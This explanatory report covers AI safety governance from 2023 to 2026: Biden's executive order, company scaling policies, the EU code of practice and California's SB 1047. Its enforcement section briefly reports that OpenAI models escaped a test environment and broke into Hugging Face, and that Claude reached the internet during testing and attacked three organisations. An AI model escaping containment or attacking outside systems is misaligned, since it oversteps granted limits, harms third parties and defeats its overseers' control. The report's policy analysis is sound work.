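President Biden signed an executive order on AI on 30 October 2023, three months after the hearing. The order was broad, with sections on competition, workers, civil rights, privacy and the government's own use of AI. Some of its safety provisions dealt with "dual-use foundation models", meaning powerful general models that could pose a serious risk to security. The first example in the definition was a model that made it substantially easier for non-experts to make or use chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons.

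Companies that were training such models, or planned to, had to tell the Commerce Department about the training, how they protected the model from theft, and how it performed in safety tests, including tests related to biological weapons. Mouton and colleagues noted that the findings did not have to be public. The order also set no score that a model had to reach. Until the department wrote a better definition, the reporting requirement applied to models trained with more than 10^26 operations. For models trained mainly on biological sequence data, such as DNA, the threshold was 10^23, a thousand times lower, presumably because a specialised model can be dangerous at a much smaller size.

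The executive order also told federal agencies to assess how AI could increase biological risks, and the White House science office to write rules for screening orders of synthetic DNA. Laboratories with federal research money would have to buy synthetic DNA from suppliers that followed the rules.

President Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025, so the reporting duty lasted less than 15 months. The Commerce Department had proposed a rule in September 2024 that would have made the reports quarterly, but it never finalized the rule.

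Most of the federal testing that survived was voluntary. CAISI tested models by agreement with the companies. The Energy Department's nuclear security agency began a formal partnership with Anthropic in February 2024 to test Claude for nuclear and radiological risks, and was still working with the company in May 2025. The Trump administration's AI Action Plan of July 2025 also called for stronger DNA screening. But when Anthropic reported its five cases in September 2026, Gounder pointed out that the company had blocked the chats voluntarily, and that gaps remained in DNA screening and in the federal rules on risky research. The compute threshold lasted better, because California's legislators adopted the figure of 10^26 for their own bills.

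### Thin, secret and self-serving?

The evidence Anthropic made public in 2023 was thin, and it was convenient for the company in at least one respect. Amodei asked Congress to require all new models to pass safety tests before release, and he warned that bad actors might repurpose open-source models if these became powerful enough. Anthropic sells access to its models and does not offer them for download, so strict limits on open release would have hurt its competitors without hurting Anthropic.

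Such suspicion has persisted. In September 2026, as Anthropic headed for a stock-market listing, the epidemiologist Katelyn Jetelina asked whether the latest warnings from AI researchers and chief executives, which went well beyond biology, were a ploy to raise a company's value. She wrote that she didn't know and that the truth was probably somewhere in the middle, in an essay republished as Portside's *What AI Can and Cannot Do in Biosecurity* (2026).

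In 2023 Amodei told the senators that rigorous standards might slow AI development substantially and that this might be necessary, which went against his company's interest. The government also never imposed the limits that would have helped Anthropic most, those on openly released models. The executive order had asked the Commerce Department to study such models, and in July 2024 the department advised against restricting them for the time being.

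Companies usually defend the secrecy by arguing that full publication would be dangerous, since a transcript of a model giving good advice about weapons would pass that advice on to readers. Other organisations share this concern. The nuclear security agency gives Anthropic only high-level results from its tests of Anthropic's model, and Active Site had an advisory board of biosecurity, virology and national security experts weigh the risks before it published.

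This defence justifies withholding the questions and answers, but not a study's design or overall scores. In January 2024, OpenAI kept nearly all of its tasks secret but published how many people took part, what they had access to and how much better they did. Anthropic had done much the same by May 2025, although it still withholds some thresholds and results from the public and shows its complete assessment only to outside testers. Anthropic could have given the Senate a similar public summary in 2023, even if it revealed only that the study had no control group.

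### The five questions

Anthropic supplied risk evidence and a proposal for mandatory testing. Developers later helped pay for better evidence through their industry body, the Frontier Model Forum, which was one of the funders of the Active Site trial.

In 2023 the public could not check Anthropic's findings, and the officials it briefed had no independent trial to compare them with. Checking had become easier by 2026. The Forum had a representative on Active Site's advisory board but no authority over the trial's design, and the researchers published a main result that gave little support to the industry's warnings. Outsiders could then reanalyse the data and disagree about what it meant.

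Probably no model had been trained with more than 10^26 operations when Biden signed the order, so the reporting duty was aimed at the next models from a handful of rich companies. Anthropic and OpenAI were already testing for biological risks, and writing up the results would have cost them very little.

The federal government gained a legal right to see test results and then gave it up. It never adopted the stronger rule Amodei had asked for, which would have required a model to pass its tests before release.

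Much of this would probably have changed anyway. Jason Matheny, the head of RAND, had raised similar concerns with the Senate in March 2023, as Amodei told the subcommittee, and OpenAI traced the worry to researchers and policymakers writing in 2022 and 2023. The other two witnesses at the July hearing, the computer scientists Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell (Hendrix 2023, *Transcript*), had signed the same public statement as Amodei on AI's threat to humanity. DNA screening and the lower threshold for biological models had little to do with Anthropic's study, which tested a general-purpose chatbot.

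The developers most plausibly influenced the order's requirement to report tests for biological weapons risk. They were among the few organisations running such tests, and Anthropic had been briefing officials on its results for some time before the order. But those briefings were private, and an official who had listened only to Matheny might have written the same clause.

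## Company safety policies and the EU code of practice

AI companies had already promised some of what Biden's executive order required. In July 2023 seven developers, including Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI, made voluntary commitments to the US government, and eight more companies joined them in September. They promised to test their systems before release, partly with independent experts, guard their models against theft, and publish what the systems could and couldn't do. The White House called the commitments a bridge to government action. The commitments didn't specify what a company should do if tests showed its model was dangerous, so it could release the model anyway without breaking its promise to test.

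To close that gap, some people in the industry also proposed in 2023 that the government license powerful models, and Anthropic wrote a policy under which it would hold back its own models. No government adopted the licences, but European rules later drew on company policies like Anthropic's.

### The call for licences

On 16 May 2023 OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, told a US Senate subcommittee that the country should create an agency to license AI models above a certain level of capability and take licences away from developers that broke its safety standards. Two months later *Frontier AI Regulation* (Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023) set out how such a system might work. Three of the paper's six lead authors worked at OpenAI or Google DeepMind, though the paper noted that the authors' employers did not necessarily endorse it.

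*Frontier AI Regulation* argued that self-regulation was unlikely to be enough. It proposed a process for setting safety standards, a requirement for developers to register and report, and a way to enforce the standards, possibly through licences. Developers might need a licence to release a model widely, just as companies need licences in other high-risk industries. They might also need one to train a model, because someone could steal or leak an unreleased model. The paper warned that licensing could be an excessive burden for the models of 2023, but said it might become justified if later ones were dangerous enough.

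Licensing is also a rule that Stigler would have expected an established company to ask for, since it can keep newcomers out. But Congress never adopted it, and OpenAI stopped asking. In May 2025 Altman told another Senate committee that requiring government approval before release would be disastrous, so a legislator who had relied on OpenAI's support in 2023 would have lost it within two years. He may have changed his mind as the politics changed, or OpenAI may have risked little by making the original offer because Congress was unlikely to accept it.

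The paper's specific proposals lasted longer than its proposal for licensing. It suggested 10^26 operations as an initial threshold for identifying the models that mattered, but said its definition was too imprecise for use in regulation. Biden's order used the same number three months later. The paper also proposed minimum standards, including outside scrutiny and release decisions based on risk assessments, and the EU's code now contains versions of these two standards.

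### How an if-then threshold works

Anthropic's responsible scaling policy of September 2023 set out what the company should do if a test showed that a model had dangerous capabilities. Anthropic describes these promises as conditional, or "if-then", commitments. Under the biological threshold, for example, if a model could significantly help someone with an undergraduate science background to make and use a weapon capable of catastrophic damage, Anthropic must have stronger safeguards in place, like those it later added for Claude Opus 4. If the safeguards aren't ready, Anthropic has to delay the model. PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development* quotes the original wording, under which the system "implicitly requires us to temporarily pause training" when the company's models get ahead of its safeguards.

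A company can't test continuously, so a model might pass the threshold between tests. The first version of Anthropic's policy added a margin to allow for this. It required new tests each time effective compute, which is computing power adjusted for improvements in training methods, grew fourfold. The tests were meant to trigger a warning at one sixth of the effective compute at which Anthropic expected danger. A model just below the warning level would therefore have reached at most two thirds of the dangerous level by the next test, which left time to prepare.

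Anthropic removed the sixfold margin in October 2024. According to the changelog in its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026), the science of testing was too immature to determine how large the margin should be, so the company would make informal estimates instead. This explanation is probably true, but nobody can check an informal estimate the way an outsider could have checked whether Anthropic kept to a factor of six.

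In May 2024, at an international summit in Seoul, 16 companies, including Amazon, Google, Meta and China's Zhipu AI, promised to adopt policies of this kind. Paskov, Berglund and colleagues (2024) quote the main commitments in *GPAI Evaluations Standards Taskforce*. The companies would set thresholds at which severe risks would be intolerable, and assess whether their models had crossed them. They also agreed not to develop or deploy a model if they could not keep its risks below the thresholds. Each company chose its own thresholds, and no regulator could punish a company that failed to keep to them. By early 2026, GovAI counted 11 companies besides Anthropic with similar frameworks.

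### Lobbying over the EU's AI Act

While companies were writing these policies, the European Union was working on a binding law. The European Commission had proposed its AI Act in 2021, before ChatGPT existed, and it mostly regulated particular uses of AI, such as hiring. General-purpose models did not fit this approach well because the same model can screen job applicants or write poems. In 2022 EU governments and members of the European Parliament were considering whether to treat such systems as high-risk, which would have brought heavy duties.

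OpenAI argued against this in a paper it sent to EU officials in September 2022. *Time* magazine obtained the paper and reported on it in June 2023, a month after Altman asked the Senate to require licences. OpenAI wrote that GPT-3 was not a high-risk system by itself, although people could use it for high-risk purposes. The text that the European Parliament then approved did not treat general-purpose systems as inherently high-risk, and gave the makers of "foundation models" a shorter list of duties. OpenAI replied that it had commented at the request of policymakers.

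The law changed in the direction OpenAI wanted, but the paper doesn't show that OpenAI caused the change. Google and Microsoft had lobbied for much the same thing. The companies also had a good argument, since a law designed around hiring software and medical devices was a poor fit for a chatbot. The episode is more damaging to OpenAI's public image than to the law, because Altman was telling legislators in Washington that AI needed strong oversight while his company had been privately telling officials in Brussels that their planned oversight was too broad.

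The next dispute was over whether foundation models should have binding rules. In November 2023 France, Germany and Italy proposed "mandatory self-regulation" through codes of conduct instead. Two European start-ups, Mistral in France and Aleph Alpha in Germany, had lobbied against binding duties, arguing that strict rules on the models would stop European companies from catching up with American ones. One of Mistral's advisers was Cédric O, a former French minister for digital affairs.

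The three governments lost most of that argument. Under the deal of December 2023, makers of general-purpose models have to document them. If a model poses a "systemic risk", its maker also has to evaluate it, reduce the risks, protect it from theft and report serious incidents. The Act presumes such a risk for any model trained with more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of the American figure. It leaves most of the details of how to meet these requirements to a code of practice. A company can show that it complies with the Act by signing the code and following it, but one that doesn't sign has to show this some other way.

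### Who wrote the code, and who signed it

Independent experts, including Yoshua Bengio, chaired the drafting of the code, and nearly 1,000 people and organisations took part. The chairs published three drafts before the final version appeared on 10 July 2025.

An April 2025 investigation by Corporate Europe Observatory, which campaigns against corporate lobbying in Brussels, and the German group LobbyControl reported that model developers had been invited to separate workshops with the chairs, while civil-society groups were mostly limited to written comments and very large online meetings. Some extra access for developers was reasonable, because drafters who want to know whether a test is feasible have to ask someone who has run it. But that doesn't explain why critics could not have attended the same workshops and disputed the answers.

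The list of risks that every signatory had to assess also narrowed. Early drafts included large-scale discrimination, but the final code names four risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control over AI; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation. Three of these were already familiar from the developers' own frameworks, while discrimination was not. The drafters may have thought that other laws covered discrimination well enough, but one would also expect this result if they had started from the companies' own list of dangers.

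OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Amazon and Mistral signed the code. xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security. Meta refused, saying that the code created legal uncertainty and went far beyond the Act, though the Act still applies to it. Meta had published a safety framework in February 2025, so having a framework doesn't fully explain who signed.

### What the code kept, tightened and dropped

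The safety and security chapter kept the if-then structure. Each signatory must write a framework that defines risk tiers by what a model can do, describes the safeguards for each tier and estimates when its models will reach the next one. This design resembles Anthropic's and OpenAI's policies. The company still decides where the tiers lie and how much risk is acceptable, but it must justify its choices to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises general-purpose models.

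The code tightens the companies' earlier commitments most clearly on outside testing. In 2023 the companies promised the White House that independent experts would do some of the testing. In Seoul, as Paskov and colleagues quote them, they agreed to consider outside evaluation results "as appropriate". The code requires independent evaluators to assess a model before its release, with two main exceptions. A company can skip this assessment if the model is similar to one already shown to be safe, or if it has searched for qualified evaluators and found none. The second exception could apply often because there are so few evaluators in the field.

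Anthropic's policy now requires less than this. Under version 3.0, the company must commission an outside review of its risk report only if the report covers a "highly capable" model and leaves out so much that readers could not judge its conclusions. A model is "highly capable" if it can compress two years of AI progress, at the 2018 to 2024 pace, into one. Even then, the reviewers would examine Anthropic's reasoning but would not have to test the model.

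The code may also be stricter than Anthropic's policy on security. On 14 May 2025, eight days before it released Claude Opus 4, Anthropic narrowed its security standard so that it no longer had to protect against sophisticated insiders, such as a skilled employee who set out to steal a model. Anthropic reasoned that the main biological danger came from large numbers of people using a model without safeguards, and that this was more likely to happen through a way around the filters than through theft. The code, published two months later, requires signatories to plan for insider threats. It doesn't specify how skilled an insider they must be able to stop, so Anthropic's narrower standard might still satisfy it.

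Signatories must also report serious incidents to the AI Office by fixed deadlines, such as five days for a serious cybersecurity breach. The companies' early policies had nothing as specific.

The main loss was in public disclosure. Anthropic publishes its whole policy, and California's SB 53 requires large developers to publish their frameworks. A company that signs the code sends its framework and its report on each model to the AI Office, but it has to publish only summaries, and only where publication would help reduce the risks. European officials therefore receive more information than the companies used to give anyone, but European citizens may learn more from what SB 53 makes companies publish than from what the code does.

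### Enforcement since August 2026

The duties for general-purpose models took effect in August 2025, but the Commission gained the power to enforce them only on 2 August 2026. By then it already had a possible case, because OpenAI had disclosed in July that its models had escaped from a test environment and broken into Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models. Anthropic also disclosed that Claude had reached the internet during testing and attacked three organisations.

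*EU's AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (Euronews, 2026) reported in October that the EU was looking into OpenAI and Anthropic. *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026) relays a Bloomberg report from 4 December that the Commission was preparing formal investigations, which might open that month or be delayed until January. The Commission confirmed only that it had asked for information and was assessing the replies. A fine could reach 3% of a company's yearly sales.

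The Act may not cover these incidents, because it exempts research and both escapes happened during tests. According to Stanciuc, Bloomberg's sources thought the incidents could still count as a failure to assess risks during internal research, but legal experts had questioned in October whether the Act covers such failures. If it doesn't, the rules have a serious gap, because developers use their most capable models internally before selling them. Both companies disclosed the incidents themselves, and those disclosures may now lead to fines. How the Commission treats the two companies could affect whether other developers disclose incidents.

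### A standard that its author can rewrite

Critics of company safety policies object that a company can rewrite its own voluntary standard when it becomes inconvenient. Their best example is Anthropic's rewrite of its policy on 24 February 2026.

Before Version 3.0, Anthropic described its policy as a promise about its own conduct. Its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) opens with a commitment "not to train or deploy" models capable of catastrophic harm without safeguards that keep the risks acceptable. Version 3.0 removed that language. It lists the strongest safeguards as recommendations for the whole industry, which Anthropic says it "cannot commit to following" on its own. The company kept its existing protections, including those against biological misuse, and promised to maintain them whatever its competitors did.

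Anthropic will still delay a highly capable model if it has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one. It will also delay if every competitor that has such a model, or soon will, can make a strong case that it has contained the risk of catastrophe, and Anthropic can't yet match them. Neither condition is met if OpenAI and Google are close behind and at least one of them is careless, which is the race that worried Karnofsky in 2022. The policy then allows Anthropic to go ahead if it publishes a report explaining why.

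Anthropic's old promise was weaker than it sounded. GovAI points to an escape clause in a footnote, which in 2023 covered only an extreme emergency, such as a clearly bad actor about to cause a global catastrophe. A later version let Anthropic lower its safeguards if any other developer was about to pass one of the thresholds without equivalent protection. Similarly, Karnofsky, who led the 2026 rewrite, writes in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (2026) that Anthropic could always revise the policy, but concedes that people could easily get the impression that it was binding itself. In the discussion under the post, one reader quoted an earlier explanation of if-then commitments, in which a developer would delay a model if its safeguards weren't ready. The reader thought it would be odd if that had silently meant "unless other companies don't delay".

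The reader has a good point, because although the footnote was public, Anthropic gained trust from the stronger reading and, as GovAI notes, did not correct it. Heidy Khlaaf is harsher in AI Now Institute's *AI company Anthropic amends core safety principle amid growing competition in sector*, arguing that the company is dropping a "veneer of safety" it had used to market itself, and that its policies neglected the ordinary harms of existing chatbots from the start.

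### Anthropic's reasons

Anthropic's main reason was that pausing alone would let less careful companies take the lead, an argument it had made before. It could have avoided the problem by defining the higher safety levels so loosely that it would always meet them, but it says it rejected this because it would have defeated the policy's purpose.

This is a reasonable argument, though the timing weakens it. According to the policy itself, the situation in which one developer pauses and less careful ones race ahead "has not yet arisen". Anthropic gave up the promise before keeping it had required a pause. A promise to pause is most useful before a pause is needed, because it discourages the release of a dangerous model and because an actual pause would be a very strong warning to governments.

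GovAI cautiously sided with Anthropic. Its reviewers doubted that the company would ever have paused, and they preferred an honest policy to a promise it would break. They also valued the addition of a public list of safety goals and of risk reports every three to six months that cover some unreleased models too. But they noted that Anthropic is "grading its own homework", because it sets the goals, judges its own progress and decides what to leave out of the reports. They added that a company that believes only collective action will work should be campaigning harder for regulation than Anthropic was.

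Anthropic has kept changing the policy. In April 2026 it made the policy stricter by giving its Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body meant to represent the company's public mission, the power to request outside reviews and approve the reviewers. By 8 July the policy had reached version 3.4, and Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, lists updated thresholds for automated AI research and for new kinds of biological and chemical weapons. Frequent revision is sensible when the science is moving this fast, but anyone who wants to hold Anthropic to its policy has to check which version applied at the time.

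GovAI had feared that other companies would use the change as an excuse to weaken their own promises. In July, Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) described an industry-wide retreat. Anthropic can't have started it, because in April 2025 OpenAI had already removed persuasion from the risks its framework tracks. The code of practice still requires signatories to assess harmful manipulation.

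### The statement of November 2026

The Center for AI Safety, a non-profit in San Francisco, published *The MisAnthropic Statement* on 18 November 2026, the day before Anthropic's shares began trading. The short statement accuses Anthropic of warning that self-improving AI could escape human control while racing to build it first, and of using its reputation for safety to attract investors, employees and the public. It concludes that Anthropic "is not a safe AI company". Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026), in *Anthropic Accused of Recklessness as it Goes Public*, counted more than 1,000 signatures within a week and put the proceeds of the share sale at more than $81 billion.

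The signatories disagree about almost everything else. They include Nate Soares, who thinks nobody should be building such systems, and Guillaume Verdon, who founded a movement to build them as fast as possible. Such broad support is striking, but it hides a disagreement about what Anthropic did wrong. The statement accuses the company of lobbying for "self-serving regulation", which could mean rules that are too heavy for its competitors. *‘Not a safe AI company’* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the organisers' announcement accuses it of lobbying to weaken safety bills. Anthropic might have done both at different times, but a legislator who agreed with the statement would not know whether to tighten the rules or relax them.

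The statement also says that Anthropic "quietly" weakened its safety pledges. That is an unfair description of the 2026 rewrite, which the company announced in a long post explaining what it was giving up. It is a fairer description of the May 2025 change, which narrowed the security standard days before it first applied. The charge about self-improving AI is the most serious, and Anthropic can't answer it by pointing to its safeguards. Its defence depends on the claim that others would build such systems anyway, and less carefully.

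At the end of the month, Amodei made a version of that defence in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), arguing that when many groups can build powerful AI, the size of the risk depends on how developers build it and how societies govern it. He also announced that Anthropic had paused the general release of new advanced models so that safety and security could catch up (Eadicicco, 2026, *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*). The company therefore held back products nine months after dropping its promise to do so, at some cost to a business that had just sold shares to the public. But a pause in general release is narrower than the pause in training that the 2023 policy had implied, and Anthropic can end it at any time.

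### The five questions

The developers supplied a draft standard, based on an idea that METR had helped to develop. Some of them also backed the code politically by signing it. OpenAI's 2022 paper was more ordinary lobbying, aimed at keeping its product out of a category with strict rules.

For three years hardly anyone outside the companies could check whether they followed their safety policies, but the AI Office now can. It can demand documents, evaluate a model itself or appoint independent experts to do so, and order a company to take a model off the market. Most of what it receives is confidential, so the public will have to judge the companies largely by what the AI Office does.

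The Act binds every developer that offers a sufficiently large model in the EU, including Chinese companies and Meta, which refused to sign the code. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google already had safety teams and frameworks, so compliance probably costs them the least relative to their size. A newcomer whose model takes more than 10^25 operations to train has to build those teams and frameworks from scratch. Mistral signed the code even though it is one of the smaller companies with the most reason to complain.

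Since August 2026, a developer that ignores its own safety policy has risked a fine and the loss of the European market, whereas in 2023 it risked some embarrassment. The code also limits what a company can achieve by rewriting its policy. Anthropic handles its legal duties in a separate compliance document, and the code still requires it to proceed with a model only if it judges the risks acceptable. The weak point is that Anthropic makes that judgement first, under criteria it wrote, and the AI Office has not yet overruled any developer's judgement.

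The EU would have had an AI law without these companies' safety policies, because the Commission proposed one two years before Anthropic published its policy. Pressure to cover general-purpose models came from the European Parliament and the sudden success of ChatGPT, and some of the industry opposed it. The developers' influence is much easier to see in the code of practice. Its drafters needed a working example of how to manage catastrophic risks from AI, and almost the only ones available came from the companies they were about to regulate.

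## California's vetoed safety bill, SB 1047

In February 2024 Scott Wiener, a Democratic state senator from San Francisco, introduced SB 1047, a bill to require developers of the largest AI models to take precautions against catastrophes. The legislature passed it in August, and Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in September. The influence of one developer, Anthropic, is unusually easy to trace because the company listed the changes it wanted in a letter and the legislature published each version of the bill.

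### What the bill first required

The 8 April version of the California Legislature's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Systems Act* (2024) covered models trained with more than 10^26 operations (the threshold in Biden's executive order) and any others likely to perform about as well. Before training such a model, the developer would have had to decide whether it could rule out a "hazardous capability", such as making it much easier to kill large numbers of people with a biological weapon or to do $500 million of damage by hacking critical infrastructure. A developer that claimed to have ruled this out would have had to certify it under penalty of perjury.

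The bill would have required a developer that couldn't rule out its model causing a catastrophe to protect the model from theft, be able to shut it down promptly, and write a "safety and security protocol", the bill's term for a safety framework. The protocol had to give "reasonable assurance" against catastrophe and describe the company's tests in enough detail for outsiders to repeat them. If an unreasonable risk remained, the company could not have started training.

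A new state agency, the Frontier Model Division, would have received developers' safety frameworks and incident reports, and could have added its own requirements. The state's attorney general could have sued companies that broke the rules. Anthropic called this pre-harm enforcement, because the state could have punished a company for careless work even if its model had caused no harm.

Legislators softened some of this before Anthropic asked them to. The company was responding to the 3 July version of the California Legislature's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act* (2024). This was the eighth revision, and by then the bill covered a model only if it also cost more than $100 million to train. In June the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee had proposed placing the new division under a board and requiring outside audits from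 2028. But a July summary of the bill by the law firm Foley & Lardner (2024) still included the shutdown duty, the division and the "reasonable assurance" standard.

### Anthropic's July letter

On 23 July Anthropic (2024) told Buffy Wicks, chair of the Assembly's appropriations committee, that it did not support the bill but would if legislators made all its proposed changes. If they made only some, it "may or may not" support the result.

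Anthropic agreed that companies lacked adequate incentives to manage catastrophic risks. It wanted every developer of a model costing more than $100 million to publish a safety framework, but it didn't want the state to decide the framework's contents. Under its proposal, the state could act before any harm occurred only if a company failed to write, publish or carry out its framework, lied about it, or created an imminent risk of catastrophe. If a poor framework contributed to a catastrophe, the company would share the legal liability, even if somebody else had misused the model.

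Anthropic's main reason was that nobody yet knew which precautions worked. Its leaders had spent months drafting their own scaling policy, and they still found many ambiguities when they first applied it to a product. A state agency that had never built a frontier model might require useless precautions. Anthropic also thought much of the opposition to the bill came from clauses that had little to do with catastrophes, so removing them could win more support.

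The point about immature science was a good one, but it is hard to reconcile with Amodei's Senate testimony a year earlier. He had urged compulsory pre-release tests, which are also a form of enforcement before harm. He may have changed his mind after trying to apply Anthropic's own policy, which didn't exist when he testified.

Relying on liability also has a serious weakness. A company can't lose more than it owns, so once a disaster is large enough to bankrupt it, the prospect of a larger one adds no deterrent. Anthropic saw an advantage in letting companies sceptical of catastrophic risk choose not to guard against it, at their own peril. But other people would bear much of that risk, and Karnofsky's argument depends most on the law restraining companies that don't believe in the danger.

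### What legislators changed

The appropriations committee approved an amended bill on 15 August. The final wording below comes from AGORA's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier AI Act (SB 1047)* (2024), an entry in a database of AI laws. The earlier wording comes from the April text or from Anthropic's description of the July text.

| Subject | Before the letter | Anthropic's request | Final bill | Met? |
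|---|---|---|---|---|
| Enforcement before harm | Large penalties possible without any harm | Only for a missing or neglected framework, lies about it, or imminent catastrophe | Penalties for safety violations only after harm or for an imminent threat; court orders possible at any time | In part |
| Content of the framework | Must give "reasonable assurance" against catastrophe | Leave the content to the company | Must meet a duty of "reasonable care"; detailed list of contents remains | In part |
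| Framework's role in court | No clause | Its quality should count in judging reasonable care | Its quality counts, as does how it compares with other developers' | In full |
| New agency | Frontier Model Division | Abolish it; let an existing agency raise the threshold | No division; an existing agency sets the compute threshold and audit rules, with a nine-member board approving them | In part |
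| Publication | Company files its framework with the division | Company publishes a redacted copy | Company publishes a redacted copy; attorney general can see the rest | In full |
| Perjury | Certificates under penalty of perjury | Remove | Signed statement, with no mention of perjury | In full |
| Uniform prices for computing and AI models | Required | Remove | Removed | In full |
| Cloud companies' checks on customers | Required | Remove | Kept | No |
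| Deadline for reporting incidents | 72 hours | 15 days | 72 hours | No |
| Whistleblowers | Broad protection, including for contractors | Employees only, on fewer subjects | Broad protection kept, including for many contractors | No |

Anthropic had the most success with its requests to change how the state could punish developers. Most of the requests that legislators refused would have reduced what the authorities could learn from whistleblowers, cloud companies or prompt incident reports. Legislators also rejected its request to remove a broad clause covering other harms of similar severity.

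The amended bill was arguably more lenient on financial penalties than Anthropic's own proposal. Anthropic would have let the state take action against a company that never published a framework, even if no harm resulted. Under the final bill, the attorney general could ask a court to make the company publish one, but could not collect a civil penalty for the omission. If a violation caused harm, the penalty was at most 10% of the cost of the computing used for training, or 30% for a repeat violation. For a model that took $100 million of computing, the maximum was therefore $10 million, or $30 million for a repeat violation, although a court could also award damages.

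Other changes made the bill stricter. It required companies to publish their frameworks, as Anthropic had asked, instead of only filing them with the state. It also required them to hire an independent auditor every year from 2026, two years sooner than the privacy committee had proposed. Companies didn't have to follow the auditor's recommendations, but they had to publish a redacted report, which would have made it harder to hide that they had ignored their own frameworks.

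Critics suspect that Anthropic was protecting Amazon, a major investor in the company and one of the largest cloud providers, when it asked unsuccessfully for the customer checks to be dropped. Anthropic said the checks duplicated existing federal requirements. That was overstated, since the Commerce Department had only proposed its rule on customer checks, and the proposal concerned foreign customers. Anthropic's reason was weak, but that doesn't prove Amazon influenced the letter.

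### The companies and investors who opposed it

Wiener had made the concessions partly to appease OpenAI, Meta and Google, according to *California A.I. Bill Is Amended; Vote Is Expected by End of August*, but the companies remained dissatisfied. On 21 August Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, told Wiener in a letter that the bill would slow innovation and drive engineers out of California, and that the federal government should set the rules. Wiener replied that Kwon had not criticised a single provision of the bill. Congress had not acted on Altman's call for licences the year before, so OpenAI was asking California to wait for a federal law that might never pass.

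Meta's objections were more specific. The European Audiovisual Observatory quotes a letter in which Rob Sherman, a Meta vice-president, argued that the bill relied on standards that did not exist and endangered the open-source models on which start-ups depend. Meta offered its models for download and could not recall them once others had copied them. The final bill eliminated the most impractical part of this problem by limiting the shutdown duty to copies under the developer's control. But a developer still had to take reasonable care that modified copies would not cause a catastrophe, and that is much harder for Meta than for Anthropic, which only sells access to its models.

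Google also disapproved of the bill, as TechRepublic's *Controversial California AI Law Moves Forward with Amendments from Anthropic* reported. Elon Musk, whose company xAI would have had to comply with the bill, publicly supported it.

Andreessen Horowitz (2024), a venture capital firm with stakes in many AI start-ups, told Wiener that the bill would hinder investment and weaken America's technological lead. The venture capital trade body, NVCA (2024), made a similar argument in a letter to Wicks. Both wrote in early August, before the amendments, so their letters don't show what they thought of the final text. A 19 August letter from members of Congress, published by House Science Committee Democrats (2024), is more useful for that. Its signatories acknowledged that the bill had improved but still saw "substantial problems" in its basic design.

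### Qualified support, then a veto

On the day OpenAI came out against the bill, Amodei wrote to Newsom. Anthropic (2024) judged the amended text about halfway between the original and its own proposal, and thought the benefits "likely outweigh" the costs, though it was not certain. Amodei said companies like his could feasibly comply. He still worried that the state might use court orders too freely, and that badly designed audits could distract from safety.

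Anthropic's letter did not endorse the bill. The company had promised its support if it got everything it asked for, and it had not. The letter still helped Wiener, because a company that would have had to obey the bill was contradicting the claim that no company could operate under it.

Newsom vetoed the bill on 29 September for reasons largely unrelated to Anthropic's complaints. In his *SB 1047 Veto Message*, Newsom (2024) argued that covering only the largest and most expensive models could give the public a "false sense of security", since smaller, specialised ones might be just as dangerous. He also objected that the bill ignored whether a system was making critical decisions or handling sensitive data, and so applied strict standards to even the most basic uses of a large model. He agreed with Wiener that California should not wait for a catastrophe, but he wanted rules based on evidence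 about what AI systems could do and how they were developing.

No version of the bill under discussion that summer would have resolved the objection about size, because the original, Anthropic's proposal and the final text all relied on a compute threshold. Extending the bill to small models would have resolved the objection, but it would also have burdened the start-ups that the investors said they were defending.

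The threshold may not have been the deciding factor either, because a year later Newsom signed SB 53, a narrower successor that also uses 10^26 operations. He began his SB 1047 veto message by noting that California was home to 32 of the world's 50 leading AI companies. Fear of driving some of them away probably influenced him more than he said, though nobody outside his office can know how much.

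The legislature was unlikely to override the governor's veto, which would have required two-thirds of each house. The Senate had passed the final bill 29 to 9, which was enough (Office of Senator Scott Wiener, *Senator Wiener’s Landmark AI Bill Heads to the Governor*). The Assembly had passed it 49 to 15, five votes short of the 54 required (Office of Senator Scott Wiener, *Senator Wiener’s Landmark AI Bill Passes Assembly*).

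### Could a stronger bill have become law?

Amodei returned to these events in December 2026, in a long post on X replying to a critic of Anthropic's lobbying. He described the company's strategy as pragmatic, according to 凤凰网's *Anthropic CEO阿莫迪将亲推美国AI监管护栏，主张联邦规则作为最低标准* (2026), a Chinese news report that includes a translation of the post. He said the original SB 1047 could never have become law and that Anthropic was seeking the strictest version that could. Critics reply that the company weakened the bill and that Newsom vetoed it anyway.

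Amodei is probably right that the original bill would have failed, since a governor who vetoed the softer version was unlikely to have signed the harsher one. But "never" is too strong. The Senate had passed an earlier version in May by 32 votes to 1, and the bill was still moving through Assembly committees at the start of July, before Anthropic sent its letter. By late August the text was milder, yet the number of senators voting against it had risen from one to nine. The campaign against the bill seems to have mattered more than the wording, so it is doubtful that rewording could have saved it.

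The claim that Anthropic wanted the strictest bill that could pass is harder to accept. Its July letter gives the claim some support, since Anthropic argued there that a narrower bill would attract wider support. But Anthropic mainly argued that pre-harm enforcement was bad policy for such a young field, which would be an odd argument from a company that favored a strict bill and worried only about its chances of passing. It is also unclear how many votes Wiener could have gained by giving companies 15 days instead of three to report an incident. Judging by the letter, Anthropic more likely wanted a law, preferred a fairly light one, and believed that a light one also had a better chance of passing.

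Anthropic's conduct after the amendments is a better test of its aims. By then it had won much of what it wanted, and Newsom had more than a month to decide. If Anthropic wanted the strongest possible bill signed, a plain endorsement would have done the company little harm and might have helped. Instead, Amodei sent a careful list of pros and cons. The list may have honestly reflected his uncertainty, but it let the governor treat even the big developer friendliest to the bill as undecided.

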